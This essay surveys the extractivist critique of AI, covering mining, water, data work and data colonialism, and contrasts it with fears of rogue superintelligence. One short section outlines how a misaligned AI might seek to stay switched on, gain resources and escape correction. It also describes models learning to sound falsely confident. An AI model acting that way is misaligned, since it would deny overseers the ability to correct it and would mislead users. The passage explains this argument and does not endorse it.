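# The extractivist account of AI: minerals, labor and data as the real danger instead of rogue superintelligence

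## What AI is made from, and what the two sides mean by danger

On the extractivist account, artificial intelligence is an industry that takes minerals, energy, water, labor and data from people and places that gain little in return. Scholars of media, geography, law and labor have developed this view since the late 2010s, together with journalists and organizers. Many of them offer it in place of the warning that a system far more capable than people could escape human control. A good number of AI researchers take that warning seriously. Critics of extraction use "danger" to mean harms such as drained aquifers and badly paid work, while researchers who worry about control mean humanity losing its say over its own future.

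### One request, traced back

In *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) traced what has to exist before OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can answer a question, much as Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler had done in 2018 for the Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Muldoon and his co-authors use "AI supply chain" to mean all the steps that make and run an AI system, from the mine to the scrapyard. They wanted to map the steps together because scholars had studied them in separate literatures, some using the term to mean software and others to mean data labeling or minerals.

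The question goes first to a data center, a building full of networked computers whose owner often rents out their capacity. A finished model there computes the reply, in a step engineers call inference. Training, which produces the model, happens earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built in Iowa. Training and inference both turn electricity into heat, and many operators use water to carry the heat away. Muldoon and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that a very large center can use 11 to 19 million litres of water a day.

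The computers rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The American firm NVIDIA designs most of the advanced ones, and other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them. TSMC prints the circuits onto thin silicon wafers using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Chips and the equipment around them need metals. Muldoon and his co-authors list tantalum, copper, silver, tin, gold, nickel and palladium, among others. *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain* (Carayannis, Kane and colleagues, 2025) adds cobalt, lithium, gallium and the rare earths. In its 2023 report on conflict minerals, NVIDIA traced its tantalum, tin and gold to 259 companies. The critics care about where the metals are found as much as about the quantity. By one estimate, about 70 percent of the deposits that hold nickel,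 zinc, cobalt or tungsten lie on Indigenous or peasant land.

It is much harder to say how much of this mining serves AI, because the same metals go into phones, cars and power lines. In 2024, chips for training AI in data centers made up less than one percent of all high-end chips, though their share was growing. Participants in the minerals workshop hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton relied largely on older mining cases because they had little data on the minerals in AI hardware.

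A model runs on hardware, but it gets its abilities from training data, the text, images and video in which the training process finds statistical patterns. OpenAI said it trained GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of the model in the first ChatGPT, on a filtered copy of much of the public web, a second set of web pages, Wikipedia, and two collections of books whose origin remains unclear. The company declined to name its sources for GPT-4, so outsiders have had to infer them from lawsuits and licensing deals.

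People then work on the data and on the model's answers. This paid work, called data work, consists of labeling, checking, filtering or producing data, and it includes content moderation. Some workers find tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, and others work in outsourcing centers, often in countries with low wages and weak labor law. One of their tasks, which matters to both camps, is to rank several answers to the same prompt for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers turn the rankings into a score, and further training pushes the model toward answers that score well. Much of what makes a chatbot seem helpful comes from this step.

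Servers eventually wear out or become outdated, and the operator sends them to landfill or recycling as electronic waste. Estimates of how soon this happens differ. Participants at the Princeton workshop spoke of replacement every two to three years, while Muldoon and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had extended the working life of their servers from four or five years to six. Neither figure is conclusive, because the workshop's is unsourced and the six years is an estimate used in company accounts. Assuming a longer life spreads the cost of each server over more years, and the change added almost $10 billion to the four firms' profits.

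### Where the word "extractivism" comes from

The word "extractivism" originally meant nearly the opposite of what it means now. In *Extractivisme et conservation de la biodiversité au Brésil*, Emperaire and Lescure (1994) trace it to the Portuguese *extrativismo*, which in Brazil meant gathering wild products such as rubber, Brazil nuts, palm fiber and maté for sale. Their definition covers both tapping a rubber tree twice a week and felling a tree for its oil, if the product is sold, but excludes gathering for local use. They report that some harvesting left the forest standing, while some helped put species such as rosewood on the endangered list. The trading system commonly kept harvesters closely dependent on a patron or merchant.

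The word "extractivism" got its favorable sense from rubber tappers. In the 1980s, the union leader Chico Mendes led forest workers in the Amazonian state of Acre in a struggle to protect the forest and the people living in it, and *El avizinhar en la consolidación del concepto de extractivismo* (Dourado da Silva and Propin Frejomil, 2024) still uses "extractivism" for that struggle. Brazil's federal conservation statute, *Lei 9985* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2000), similarly defines *extrativismo* as the sustainable gathering of renewable natural resources.

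Elsewhere in Latin America, opponents of mining and oil projects turned the word into an accusation. Riofrancos (2020), in *Extractivism and Extractivismo*, follows this usage to left-wing intellectuals and grassroots activists, Indigenous and environmental movements above all, in years when high commodity prices and left-wing governments coincided. The tightest definition comes from the Uruguayan researcher Eduardo Gudynas, who first presented it at workshops in 2008. Gudynas (2015), in *Extractivismos*, sets three conditions, and an activity has to meet all of them:

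- People remove the resource in large volume or with high environmental intensity.
- It leaves the country raw or barely processed.
- At least half of it goes to export.

When Gudynas measures the volume of extraction, he counts all the material a mine moves, which is about 7,500 tonnes for one tonne of silver. A sand quarry doesn't meet his definition of extractivism, however ugly it is, because builders use the sand domestically. Small-scale gold mining in the Amazon does meet it, because the many small operations add up and the gold is exported. Soy plantations can meet it too. Gudynas knows the Brazilian sense of "extractivism" but doesn't use it.

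The Ecuadorian economist Alberto Acosta uses almost the same definition in *Extractivism and neoextractivism*. He traces the pattern back 500 years to the conquest of the Americas, Africa and Asia, when some regions began to export nature and others to import it. He says the exporters gain so little because mines and oil wells have few ties to the surrounding economy. They need a lot of capital but few workers, and most of their machines and expertise come from abroad. In a boom, export earnings push up the currency and cheap imports undercut local producers. When prices fall, the debts from the good years remain. Acosta does not think this outcome is inevitable. The World Bank has long taken a more favorable view of extraction. Gudynas reports that it credits oil, gas and minerals with great potential to reduce poverty, create jobs and fund governments.

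The Argentine sociologist Maristella Svampa argues that by the 2000s extractivism had become accepted policy across the political left and right. In *Resource Extractivism and Alternatives*, Svampa (2012) calls this the "Commodities Consensus", a shared bet on exporting raw materials on a large scale while prices were high. Under Brazil's left-wing president Lula da Silva, primary products rose from 48.5 percent of exports in 2003 to 60.9 percent in 2009. Svampa also counts the waterways, harbors and dams that governments planned to get the goods out as part of extractivism, so the term already covers more than removing a resource.

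The political theorists Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson did much to extend the idea of extraction from minerals to data. In *On the multiple frontiers of extraction* (2017), they argue that extraction happens whenever capital draws on something that lies outside it and that it did not make. This includes both ore and the cooperation of ordinary people, who post, shop and travel, leaving traces that a company can gather and mine for correlations. On this reading, Uber uses data to extract skill and labor from drivers it does not employ, large retailers extract by coordinating suppliers and pushing costs back onto them, and lenders extract by acquiring claims on wealth that others have yet to produce.

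The two theorists widen the concept of "extraction", but they decline to make "extractivism" the name for present-day capitalism. They find the word too closely tied to literal digging and harvesting, and they distrust any attempt to define a whole economy by one of its sectors. Mezzadra went further with Verónica Gago in *A Critique of the Extractive Operations of Capital* (2018), where they propose an expanded concept of extractivism itself.

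Gudynas objects to the broadening use of the word "extractivism". He criticizes writers who speak of extractivisms of the mind or the emotions, and he rejects the word as a synonym for capitalism. Riofrancos, who is more sympathetic to the broader use, lists urban, financial, green and data extractivism and remarks that "nearly anything, then, can be extracted".

Of the steps behind a request to ChatGPT, only mining copper or lithium for export meets Gudynas's three conditions for extractivism. The data center does not meet them, and neither do ranking answers and copying web pages, which remove no natural resource. A critic who calls the entire chain extractivist is therefore using the wider sense of the word, and needs to show that taking someone's text or cheap labor resembles taking ore in the respects that matter. Mezzadra and Neilson supply part of that argument, but they also warn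 that such taking mixes with ordinary exploitation at work until the two can be hard to tell apart. This suggests that "extraction" alone will not explain what is wrong with a data worker's contract.

### The fear of losing control

The warning about rogue superintelligence uses three main terms. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, not just in one such as chess. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. A mild case can arise when the people who rank a model's answers for training tend to prefer a confident tone, and the model learns to sound sure of itself even when it is wrong.

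Researchers who fear a loss of control reason roughly as follows. Engineers train a modern AI system by reinforcing behavior that scores well, rather than by writing its goals line by line. A system could score well while having any of several aims, including some that nobody wanted, and engineers cannot yet reliably tell which it has acquired. Whatever the aim, a system that plans ahead will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on and by gaining money, computing power or influence. People can correct a weak system that behaves this way, but they may be unable to correct one that plans, persuades and writes software better than they do, in which case a single failure could be permanent. Researchers disagree widely about how likely each step is, and skeptics reject some outright.

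Paying workers decently and using recycled metal would not make a superintelligence controllable. The extractivist complaint would also still apply if misalignment were completely solved, because a system that did exactly what its owners wanted could still draw on a contested river and depend on the work of people earning very little.

### Changing the question

Because of that independence, the extractivist reply to existential risk is usually a counter-framing, meaning that it answers one account of the problem with a rival account of where the problem lies. A refutation accepts the question and disputes the answer. Suppose people keep dying at a road junction and the town council asks how to make drivers more careful. Someone who shows that the drivers were already careful has refuted the council. An engineer who says the junction is badly built has offered a counter-framing. That claim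 leaves open whether the drivers are reckless, but it gives the council a different question to consider and makes different people answerable for the deaths.

The extractivist account of AI replaces the question of whether a superintelligence could escape control with questions about who supplies the industry, who profits and who is harmed. Critics often combine this change of question with an attempt to refute the superintelligence claim. Carayannis and colleagues record a workshop participant who called artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, both speculative and a means of stoking existential fears. Calling it speculative is the start of a refutation, which needs evidence about what AI systems can do. The remark about stoking fears concerns the effect of the talk, and it could be true even if such a machine arrived next year. The participant's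 example was the fear that China would get there first, which is a worry about a rival state and different from the worry that nobody would be in control.

The extractivist account can succeed as a counter-framing even if the warning about rogue superintelligence is true. Critics who call loss of control the wrong question, rather than one of two questions, have to show that asking it does harm. They usually make the distraction claim, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or regulation away from harms that AI causes now. Evidence from news coverage, budgets and laws can count for or against this claim. If it fails, people can go on asking both questions.

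## The extractivist account: one system of mines, workers and data

Copper mining, content moderation and the copying of books usually fall to different scholars and different regulators. Proponents of the extractivist account have to show that these things belong together, because a list of separate grievances could not replace the warning about superintelligence as an account of AI. They argue that in each case a firm pays little for what it takes and leaves much of the burden with whoever supplied it. They also argue that gathering more data causes a firm to need more chips, electricity and people to check the results.

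### The Echo from birth to death

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) gave the account its central image, a single large diagram of the life of one Amazon Echo, published with an essay in 21 parts. Crawford was then at New York University and Microsoft Research, and Joler runs an investigative data lab in Serbia. The V&A museum in London catalogues the work as a visual essay.

Crawford and Joler start from a scene in an Amazon advertisement, in which a woman carrying a sleeping child asks the Echo to turn on the hall lights. Their diagram runs from left to right, starting with rock that took billions of years to form and continuing through mines, smelters, component makers, assembly lines and data centers to a dump, where the device goes back into the ground. It also runs from top to bottom, from the woman's request to the store of human writing, images and video on which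 engineers train AI systems. Crawford and Joler see this dependence on human material as a key difference between AI and other consumer technology.

Crawford and Joler build the diagram out of triangles, adapted from Karl Marx by way of the media theorist Christian Fuchs. One corner is labor power, which Marx calls the subject. Another is the means of production, the object that labor works on, and the third is the product, which combines the two. For example, a miner digs ore, which becomes the resource in the next triangle, where smelter workers turn it into metal. The metal then becomes the resource for a component maker. They also mark the waste, the hazards and the owner's profit along the way.

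*Anatomy of an AI System* compares the supply chain to a Sierpinski triangle, a figure made of smaller copies of itself, because each stage takes in the products of the stages before it. The miner and the ore form the smallest triangle. The finished Echo is the largest, with Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, at the top. On this view, Amazon cannot treat the mine as somebody else's business, because the mine is part of how the Echo is made. But the comparison doesn't show how much of each stage's output goes into the Echo, so it represents a mine that supplies a thousand industries the same way as a plant that assembles only Echos.

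The owner of the Echo has four roles at once in this scheme. She is a consumer because she bought the device, and a resource because Amazon keeps her voice commands to enlarge its collection of recorded speech. She is a worker because her reactions correct the system. Amazon can infer that a reply failed if she repeats or rewords her question, and that a command worked if a lamp comes on. She is also a product, a role Crawford and Joler explain less fully, though their diagram lists the user as an "object of analysis and targeting". Calling all of this work is a stretch, since she does it without noticing and gets a useful device in return, but Amazon would otherwise have to pay somebody for the same corrections.

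Crawford and Joler borrow the word "extractivism" from Mezzadra and Neilson, who were warier of it, to name what these kinds of taking have in common.

### A dollar a day against $275 million

The essay compares the incomes of cobalt miners and Bezos. Amnesty International had reported that miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo earned about a dollar a day, and that some were children as young as seven. Bezos made an average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018, according to Bloomberg's index of billionaires. A miner would need to work 275 million days, or about 753,000 years without a day off, to earn what Bezos made in one day. Crawford and Joler put the figure at more than 700,000 years.

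No plausible correction to the miner's pay closes that gap. At ten dollars a day, the answer would still be 75,000 years. But the calculation compares a wage of a dollar a day with the $275 million figure, which measures a rise in the estimated value of what Bezos owned, mostly Amazon shares, over five good months. In a period when the shares fell, the same method would give him a negative income. Comparing wages with wages gives a much smaller ratio, since the highest pay on the diagram is around $16,000 a month, roughly 500 times the miner's. Most of the rest of the gap comes from ownership, as a Marxist would expect.

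The sum also doesn't show that Bezos's fortune came from the miner. The cobalt goes into rechargeable batteries, and the Echo plugs into the wall unless its owner uses a battery base. Amnesty's research covered the batteries of 16 multinational brands, and Crawford and Joler do not trace how much of Amazon's value depends on Congolese ore. Their figure is good evidence of how far apart two people in the same economy can be. To show that the miner's poverty produced Bezos's wealth, they would have to trace the money through the supply chain, and they explain why this is hard. Intel, for example, took more than four years to understand its own suppliers well enough to rule out tantalum from the Congo.

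### From the mine to outer space

In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford (2021) turned the diagram into a general account of AI as an extractive industry. She begins with Clever Hans, a performing horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioners. Beer, in *AI as extraction*, describes the chapters as moving from earth and labor through data, classification and affect to the state and power, with a coda on space.

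In the chapter "Earth", Crawford drives away from Silicon Valley to Silver Peak, Nevada, where a chemical company pumps lithium brine into ponds and leaves it to evaporate. On the way she recalls that gold and silver mining built San Francisco in the nineteenth century and wrecked rivers and forests too far away for most residents to see. She argues that mining is profitable only because other people bear its costs. She finds the same arrangement in Baotou in Inner Mongolia, where waste from processing rare earths has filled an artificial lake more than five miles across. Rare earths such as neodymium are fairly common in the ground. Following the writer Tim Maughan, Crawford attributes China's hold on the supply mainly to its willingness to tolerate the pollution.

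She extends the argument to the nineteenth century and to water use. Victorian engineers insulated undersea telegraph cables with gutta-percha, a latex from a Southeast Asian tree, and by the early 1880s their demand had nearly wiped out the tree. In drought-stricken Utah, the US National Security Agency refused to tell local journalists whether its new data center would use 1.7 million gallons of water a day, citing national security.

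"Labor" covers underpaid piece workers on digital platforms and customers who do unpaid tasks to keep an automated service running. A reviewer in the journal boundary 2 explains that Crawford also describes "Potemkin AI", systems that work only because of people the customer never sees. A company can profit from such a system even if the system does a worse job than the staff it replaces, because the company saves the wages of a whole call center while its customers wait on hold.

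The data chapter covers collections of images and text that researchers assembled without asking for consent. "Classification" is about the categories people impose on such material. Its main example is ImageNet, a vast set of labeled photographs, and it also covers Amazon's failed project to sort job applicants. In "Affect", Crawford discusses software meant to read emotions from faces. She objects that its makers relied on the psychologist Paul Ekman's disputed coding system, which drew on posed photographs. She does not address the reply that human interviewers may be more biased than the software.

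"State" covers both the surveillance programs that Edward Snowden exposed and Project Maven, a US military image-recognition program that Google's employees protested against. In the conclusion, "Power", she describes AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, as the result of an enormous amount of computation, and disputes the idea that it was an otherworldly mind. The coda is about technology billionaires who hope to escape the earth's depletion by going into space.

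Several of these chapters are not about extraction in the ordinary sense. A person is wronged when a program mislabels her as angry, but nobody has taken a resource from her. Crawford connects the later chapters to the earlier ones through power. She asks "what is being optimized, and for whom, and who gets to decide", a line that a reviewer for the scholarly network HASTAC highlights. That question applies to hiring programs as well as lithium ponds, which makes the book broader than the phrase "extractive industry" suggests.

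### Why earth, labor and data together

Crawford told MIT Technology Review (2021) that people had come to see AI as a purely technical system, objective and neutral. A leading textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, presents AI as intelligent agents that choose the best possible action, a definition that doesn't mention mines or data workers. Crawford wanted to study how AI is made "in the broadest sense", and concluded that it is neither artificial nor intelligent. Her evidence bears much more on whether AI is artificial than on whether it is intelligent, because a system can depend on cobalt and badly paid labeling and still be extremely capable.

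Crawford's argument for joining the three inputs starts with how engineers improve their systems. In the years before the book appeared, they got better results mostly by using more data and computation. She cites an OpenAI estimate that the computation used for a single model had grown tenfold every year since 2012. More computation requires more chips and power, and so more mining. This is what she means when she writes that data mining "propels the old extractivism of traditional mining". The link is causal, so it would hold even if copying text were nothing like digging ore.

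She also argues that distance hides the harm. Companies buy through layers of contractors and traders, so each firm can plausibly deny knowing what happens two steps further down. The word "cloud" suggests something weightless, and most data centers stand far from the cities that use them. Crawford told the magazine Ding that the links between these places are "intentionally obfuscated". She borrowed a phrase from the philosophers Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, who describe a dual operation of "abstraction and extraction". On this view, the more abstract a product looks, the less people ask where its materials came from. By the same argument, a scholar who studies only the algorithm also leaves out where the materials came from.

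In the strongest version of the account, an industry whose demand for all its inputs rises together, and whose buyers rarely see the suppliers, will tend to push harms onto people who have little power to refuse them. Rules for one part of the supply chain can miss problems elsewhere. For example, a rule against metals that finance war does not protect rivers near a mine that funds no fighting, and Crawford complains that companies have used the attention to conflict minerals to distract from the harms of mining in general.

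### Doubts about the method

Reviewers mostly admired the book, but some had reservations about its method. Beer found its attention to physical things compelling but wondered whether one analysis can hold so many of them together when the subject is as vast as AI. He added that thinking in terms of an atlas is itself extractive, since it draws out relations that often stay buried. A reviewer for SCL, a British society for technology law, observed that the image of the atlas sets up a colonial interpretation that runs through the later chapters. If so, the book may assume part of what its evidence was supposed to establish.

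Crawford answers the worry about scope in her introduction, where she describes an atlas as a book of partial maps, each drawn with a particular view of what matters. She told Ding that the wider view shows effects that a narrow focus on technical innovation misses. She also pointed out that supply chains are hard to research even for the companies that depend on them. Both points are fair and justify an overview as a first step, but they don't help a reader decide how much weight to give each map.

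Crawford's figures need more care than her reviewers gave them. In 2018 she and Joler put the lithium in a Tesla battery at about seven kilograms. Her book gives 138 pounds, or 63 kilograms, for a Model S, perhaps because one source counted the metal and the other a lithium compound. The number of Intel suppliers is given as more than 19,000 in the essay, more than 16,000 in the book and 9,000 in the interview. Crawford also writes that a mature gutta-percha tree gave about eleven ounces of latex and that a ton took 900,000 trees, but at eleven ounces each, a ton takes about 3,000. The 900,000 figure is close to what the whole first transatlantic cable, which used 250 tons, would have needed. The tree disappeared either way, but the numbers matter because the book argues from scale.

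A more substantial objection concerns Silver Peak, the lithium mine where the journey begins. *The supply chain capitalism of AI* (Valdivia, 2024) notes that lithium, though often discussed in connection with AI, is not a key element in its supply chain. The chips are mainly silicon and copper. Crawford's pages on Silver Peak are largely about electric cars, though she also mentions phones, home assistants and backup batteries in data centers. A year after the objection, Muldoon and colleagues, including Valdivia, also listed lithium for those backup batteries. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as part of AI. Lithium matters a good deal if every phone that runs an assistant counts, but if only data centers count, it matters only for backup power.

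### Querétaro's water

Valdivia, who works at the Oxford Internet Institute, narrowed the subject to one place and went to see it. She takes her guiding concept, "supply chain capitalism", from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who wrote about companies such as Walmart and Nike. It refers to chains of subcontractors that are legally independent but must submit to the discipline of the whole chain. The concept explains how a company can shape conditions in a distant workplace without being legally responsible for them, which the metaphor of extraction does not explain. Tsing also argued that such chains profit from differences of class, sex and race. Valdivia illustrates the hierarchy with hourly pay of €5 for a miner in Brazil, under €2 for a data labeler and €75 for an engineer at OpenAI. The figures are rough because they come from salary websites and a press report, but unlike the Bezos sum,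 they compare wages with wages.

She spent three months in Mexico and interviewed 16 people, including industry staff, environmental activists and residents. The state of Querétaro, two hours' drive from Mexico City, had ten data centers and plans for 18 more. It was already an industrial center because of its car and aerospace factories, and the state government was so keen on data centers that it handed public land to one of the companies.

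In October 2023 Valdivia came across a protest in front of the city hall. People from Maconí, an Indigenous community about 150 kilometers away, had walked for five days to get there. In 2006 they had agreed to let the government take water from their springs in return for drinking water and better infrastructure. The government built a 123-kilometer aqueduct, which carries almost 50 million cubic meters a year to the city and its industrial parks, but according to Valdivia, the government never kept its promises to the community. One man described a four-hour trip every day to fetch 10 or 20 liters.

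Valdivia treats this as a harm of AI's supply chain, but her evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The agreement over the springs is much older than the AI boom, and the aqueduct serves households as well as industry. A local group, Bajo Tierra Museo del Agua, reports that industry's share of water consumption rose from 4 percent in 2003 to 40 percent in 2018, before ChatGPT existed. The man from Maconí also blamed a mine and two years without rain. Some of the data centers only store files, and Valdivia could not learn how much water any of them used. She does establish that officials were courting an industry that needs water for cooling in a state where people already lacked water, and that outsiders could not find out how much it would take. Her fieldwork supports Crawford's argument best on this kind of secrecy.

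### ChatGPT's chain as a framework

Where Valdivia studied a place, Muldoon and colleagues took a single product, ChatGPT, and divided its supply chain into four spheres:

- AI infrastructure consists of minerals, chips, software and data centers.
- AI preparation covers datasets, the design and training of models, and data work.
- AI deployment is the sale of the finished system, including to companies that build their own products on it.
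- E-waste is what remains of the hardware.

The division extends Crawford's account by treating software separately, which matters because NVIDIA's customers depend on its programs as well as its chips. It also adds feedback between the spheres, since a company keeps refining a model after selling it and has to move, store or delete its data when the servers wear out.

Muldoon and his co-authors focus more than Crawford on where someone could intervene. When a stage of the supply chain depends on very few companies, those companies gain power, but regulators can also inspect them and their workers can withhold labor. Muldoon and his co-authors also expect new alliances between data workers, artists whose work was used in training sets, and communities near data centers. They concede that there are few examples, most of which are one-sided gestures of support rather than joint organizing.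 For a legal model, they look to Germany, which requires companies with at least 1,000 employees to police their suppliers. OpenAI had only about 1,200 employees in 2024, so smaller AI firms could escape a similar rule however long their supply chains are.

The map's makers acknowledge that it has gaps. They gathered no new data and worked from company statements, journalism and earlier studies. OpenAI has not disclosed all the software behind ChatGPT, so the makers filled in some of it from standard industry practice. They also warn that a Chinese firm's chain would look very different, with the annotation done inside China. The map shows researchers what to look for in other cases, but its proportions may not carry over.

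### Footprints instead of extraction

The economic sociologist Paola Tubaro accepts much of this picture but doubts that "extractivism" is the best tool for studying it. In *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025), she calls extraction, as Crawford uses it, a generic metaphor that researchers cannot easily turn into things to observe or count. She thinks "extractivism" works better as a broad organizing idea, like "globalization". It draws attention to deep forces but does not show who suffers which harm.

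Tubaro's alternative comes from environmental accounting. In the 1990s ecologists began to calculate an ecological footprint, the area of land that a population needs to supply what it consumes and absorb its waste. Others adapted the method to carbon, water and materials, and then to work. A "bad labor" footprint adds up harms such as child labor, forced labor and damage to workers' health along a country's supply chains. Her dual footprint combines the material and labor versions. It covers the total impact of AI on the natural and social environments that supply its resources, and ties each impact to a place and a stage of production.

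She tests the idea on two sets of countries. Argentina supplies the United States with both lithium and data work. Many of its data workers are university-educated men in their twenties and thirties who have another job and take on platform tasks to earn dollars while the economy is unstable. They can do this only because the other employer provides social insurance, so the platform benefits from protections that an Argentine firm pays for. Some of the earnings pass through informal currency markets and may go untaxed.

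Madagascar's minerals and data work go to different buyers. East Asian countries took about two thirds of the nickel and almost half of the cobalt that the island exported in 2023, much of it from Ambatovy, a mine owned by a Japanese and South Korean joint venture. The data work goes mostly to France, the former colonial power. Because home internet is expensive, small local companies provide offices and computers. Nine out of ten data workers are under 35, and three quarters have a degree. Yet their pay is so low relative to the cost of living in the capital that many still live with their parents and rely on family to cover the shortfall.

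These cases help explain how an underpaid job resembles a mine, which is a difficulty for the wider use of "extraction". Tubaro argues that both shift burdens onto people outside the transaction. A mine's neighbors live with the damage, and a data worker's parents or other employer cover part of the cost of keeping that worker housed and insured. She argues that such an arrangement cannot sustain itself, because the industry does not maintain the conditions its own production depends on. Her argument applies to ordinary employment as well as platform work, whereas earlier theories of digital extraction dealt mainly with value taken outside conventional salaried jobs.

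The two cases can't show how often mining and data work occur together, because Tubaro picked countries that export both, and many places supply only one. She also does not establish what share of the lithium or nickel goes into equipment for AI. Official statistics have no clear category for AI or data work, so she uses "footprint" descriptively, without the accounting that made the concept appealing. Like Crawford's metaphor, her footprint is not yet a measurement, but it does specify what to measure. As a start, she proposes that AI researchers who already report their models' carbon emissions also report how many data workers they used, where those people live and what they earned.

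## Is taking data a form of colonial extraction?

Tubaro's footprint can account for the damage around a mine and the family support that supplements a data worker's low pay. It is less useful for the text, voices and photographs that go into training data, because the people who made them usually still have them afterwards. Nick Couldry, a sociologist of media at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a communications scholar at the State University of New York, argue that companies have still taken something. Their thesis, data colonialism, is that taking data from human life continues the colonial seizure of land and resources in a new form. The vocabulary has spread well beyond universities. Couldry and Mejias (2026) note in *AI's Colonial Reckoning* that Pope Leo XIV used the word "colonialism" that year in an encyclical about the power of the AI industry.

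### What the companies take

In *Preface for The Costs of Connection*, the opening of their 2019 book, Couldry and Mejias define data more narrowly than most people would. They count a shopping list as data if it is typed into a Google app but not if it is written on paper, because only the typed list enters a system that a company owns and can profit from. They also describe the novelist Sally Rooney, who had fainting spells because she forgot to drink water. She turned to an app for reminders, so something her body used to do unaided now ran through a company's software.

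Couldry and Mejias think companies are turning every part of life into a source of profit by taking data from it, and that social media is only the most visible case. In their Harvard talk *Colonized by Data* (2019), they listed monitored workplaces, delivery tracking and smart fridges as other examples.

Couldry and Mejias compare data collection to colonialism because both serve to obtain resources on a large scale and draw economic value from them. Colonial powers acquired land, minerals and the bodies of people to work them, and companies now acquire human life in the form of data. Colonial profits helped bring about industrial capitalism, and Couldry and Mejias predict that data may similarly lead to a new stage of capitalism that nobody can yet name. They say the first transition took about two centuries, so no evidence available now could confirm or refute this prediction.

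Couldry and Mejias take a longer historical view than Shoshana Zuboff, who made the best-known case against data-gathering companies in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they read Zuboff as describing a recent, deviant form of American capitalism that reform could correct. They think reforming Google and Facebook would leave most of the problem in place.

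The thesis extends easily to generative AI. In *AI as knowledge capture and colonial landgrab*, Couldry (2023) said that AI treats everything people have written, said or drawn as its "data territory".

### How it comes to look free

European colonizers justified taking land with the doctrine of *terra nullius*, land that belongs to no one. Couldry and Mejias find the same reasoning in how companies talk about data. They told Anna D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books in 2024 that people hear data described as abundant, ownerless and useless until someone with advanced technology refines it. If that were true, the people it came from would have nothing to sell, and the company that processed it would deserve the proceeds.

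The slogan "data is the new oil" supports the idea that data is extracted, but Couldry and Mejias (2019) reject the slogan in *Making data colonialism liveable*. Oil was in the ground before anyone drilled for it, but a record of someone's sleep exists only because a company built a device to make one. They argue that calling data a natural resource hides the decision to collect it. Yet the catalogue description of their second book, *Data Grab* (2024), uses the oil slogan and calls data one of "our most basic natural resources", which shows how hard it is to argue that someone has stolen data without first treating it as a thing.

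*Data Grab* describes the colonial method with four verbs: explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. According to Mavrlja (2024), in *Mejias and Couldry's Data Grab*, the book also presents promises of convenience, connection and scientific progress as modern equivalents of the civilizing mission.

One comparison concerns consent. At Harvard, Couldry and Mejias compared the *requerimiento* to an old version of the terms for Google's Chrome browser. From 1513, Spanish conquerors read out the *requerimiento* before attacking a settlement. It ordered the inhabitants to submit to the Church and the Crown and threatened them with war and enslavement if they refused. The conquerors read it in Spanish, which the inhabitants did not understand. Under the Chrome terms, users gave Google a perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free license to whatever they posted through the browser.

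Both texts produced a record of consent from people who had not understood what they were agreeing to. But a person who disliked Google's terms could use another browser, and Google later changed the clause. The license was also non-exclusive, so users could still publish, sell or delete their own copies, whereas people in a conquered village lost their land.

### Copying, violence and what the word explains

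The most obvious difficulty for the thesis is that copying data doesn't use it up. A silver mine eventually runs out, but a million companies can copy the same novel without taking it from anyone. Couldry and Mejias reply that constant tracking takes something other than the data. Drawing on the philosophers Hegel and Enrique Dussel, they say a free person needs some space for thought that no outside system enters, and that continuous monitoring wears this space away. This reply works reasonably well for a watch that records its owner's pulse all day, but it does little to explain what is taken when a company copies a novel, since copying a published book monitors nobody. Where the reply does work, the harm comes from surveillance, which would be just as bad if whoever did the monitoring made no money from it.

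Several writers who share their politics also doubt that data resembles a raw material. The Transnational Institute's *Digital capitalism is a mine not a cloud* instead describes data as human experience and social relations that companies have turned into a commodity. The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun (2025), in *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, generally admires *Data Grab* but finds its extraction metaphor misleading, because data has no raw form. Datasets sort people into categories, such as gender or race, and those categories shape how institutions treat them. She thinks this is less like stealing a community's oil than like rebuilding a fishing town without piers. The rebuilding could harm the town even if the builder paid for everything, so theft is a poor description of the harm.

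The communication scholars Segura and Waisbord objected in 2019 that data companies do not use brutal physical force, so their methods are not colonialist and "data extractivism" would be a more accurate name. Couldry and Mejias concede the difference but deny that it matters much. They say that colonial methods always varied, that law and science replaced much of the force as colonies matured, and that the lasting feature was a claim by a few to the whole world's resources. This is accurate about many colonies, but colonial courts had soldiers behind them, and a company that enforces its terms by closing an account has much weaker means of enforcement. Couldry and Mejias's phrase at Harvard, "No violence necessary yet", suggests that the absence of violence is temporary but gives no reason to expect violence later.

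Couldry and Mejias insist that they do not mean colonialism as a metaphor, so their definition has to be broad enough to include Chrome but still exclude ordinary business. Calzati (2020) argues in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* that they treat colonialism as a fixed essence and neglect its history, and that their theory fits China particularly badly. Couldry and Mejias reply to such critics that it would be a mistake to assume data collection works the same way everywhere, but that companies promote the same idea everywhere and a general theory can oppose it. Halpern, commenting on work by Azadeh Akbari, accepts that colonial logics still shape data systems but wants scholars to trace them through particular colonies and archives, which is a more demanding standard than finding a resemblance between two documents five centuries apart.

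The fullest challenge comes from Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, in *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter. He argues that writers on "digital empires" oversimplify what empires were. Empires ruled cheaply through local intermediaries, whom historians call compradors, and they traded as well as plundered. He also thinks these writers ignore pleasure. People get films, conversation and saved time from their devices, and a critic who calls all of this a myth will struggle to explain why so few want to be liberated.

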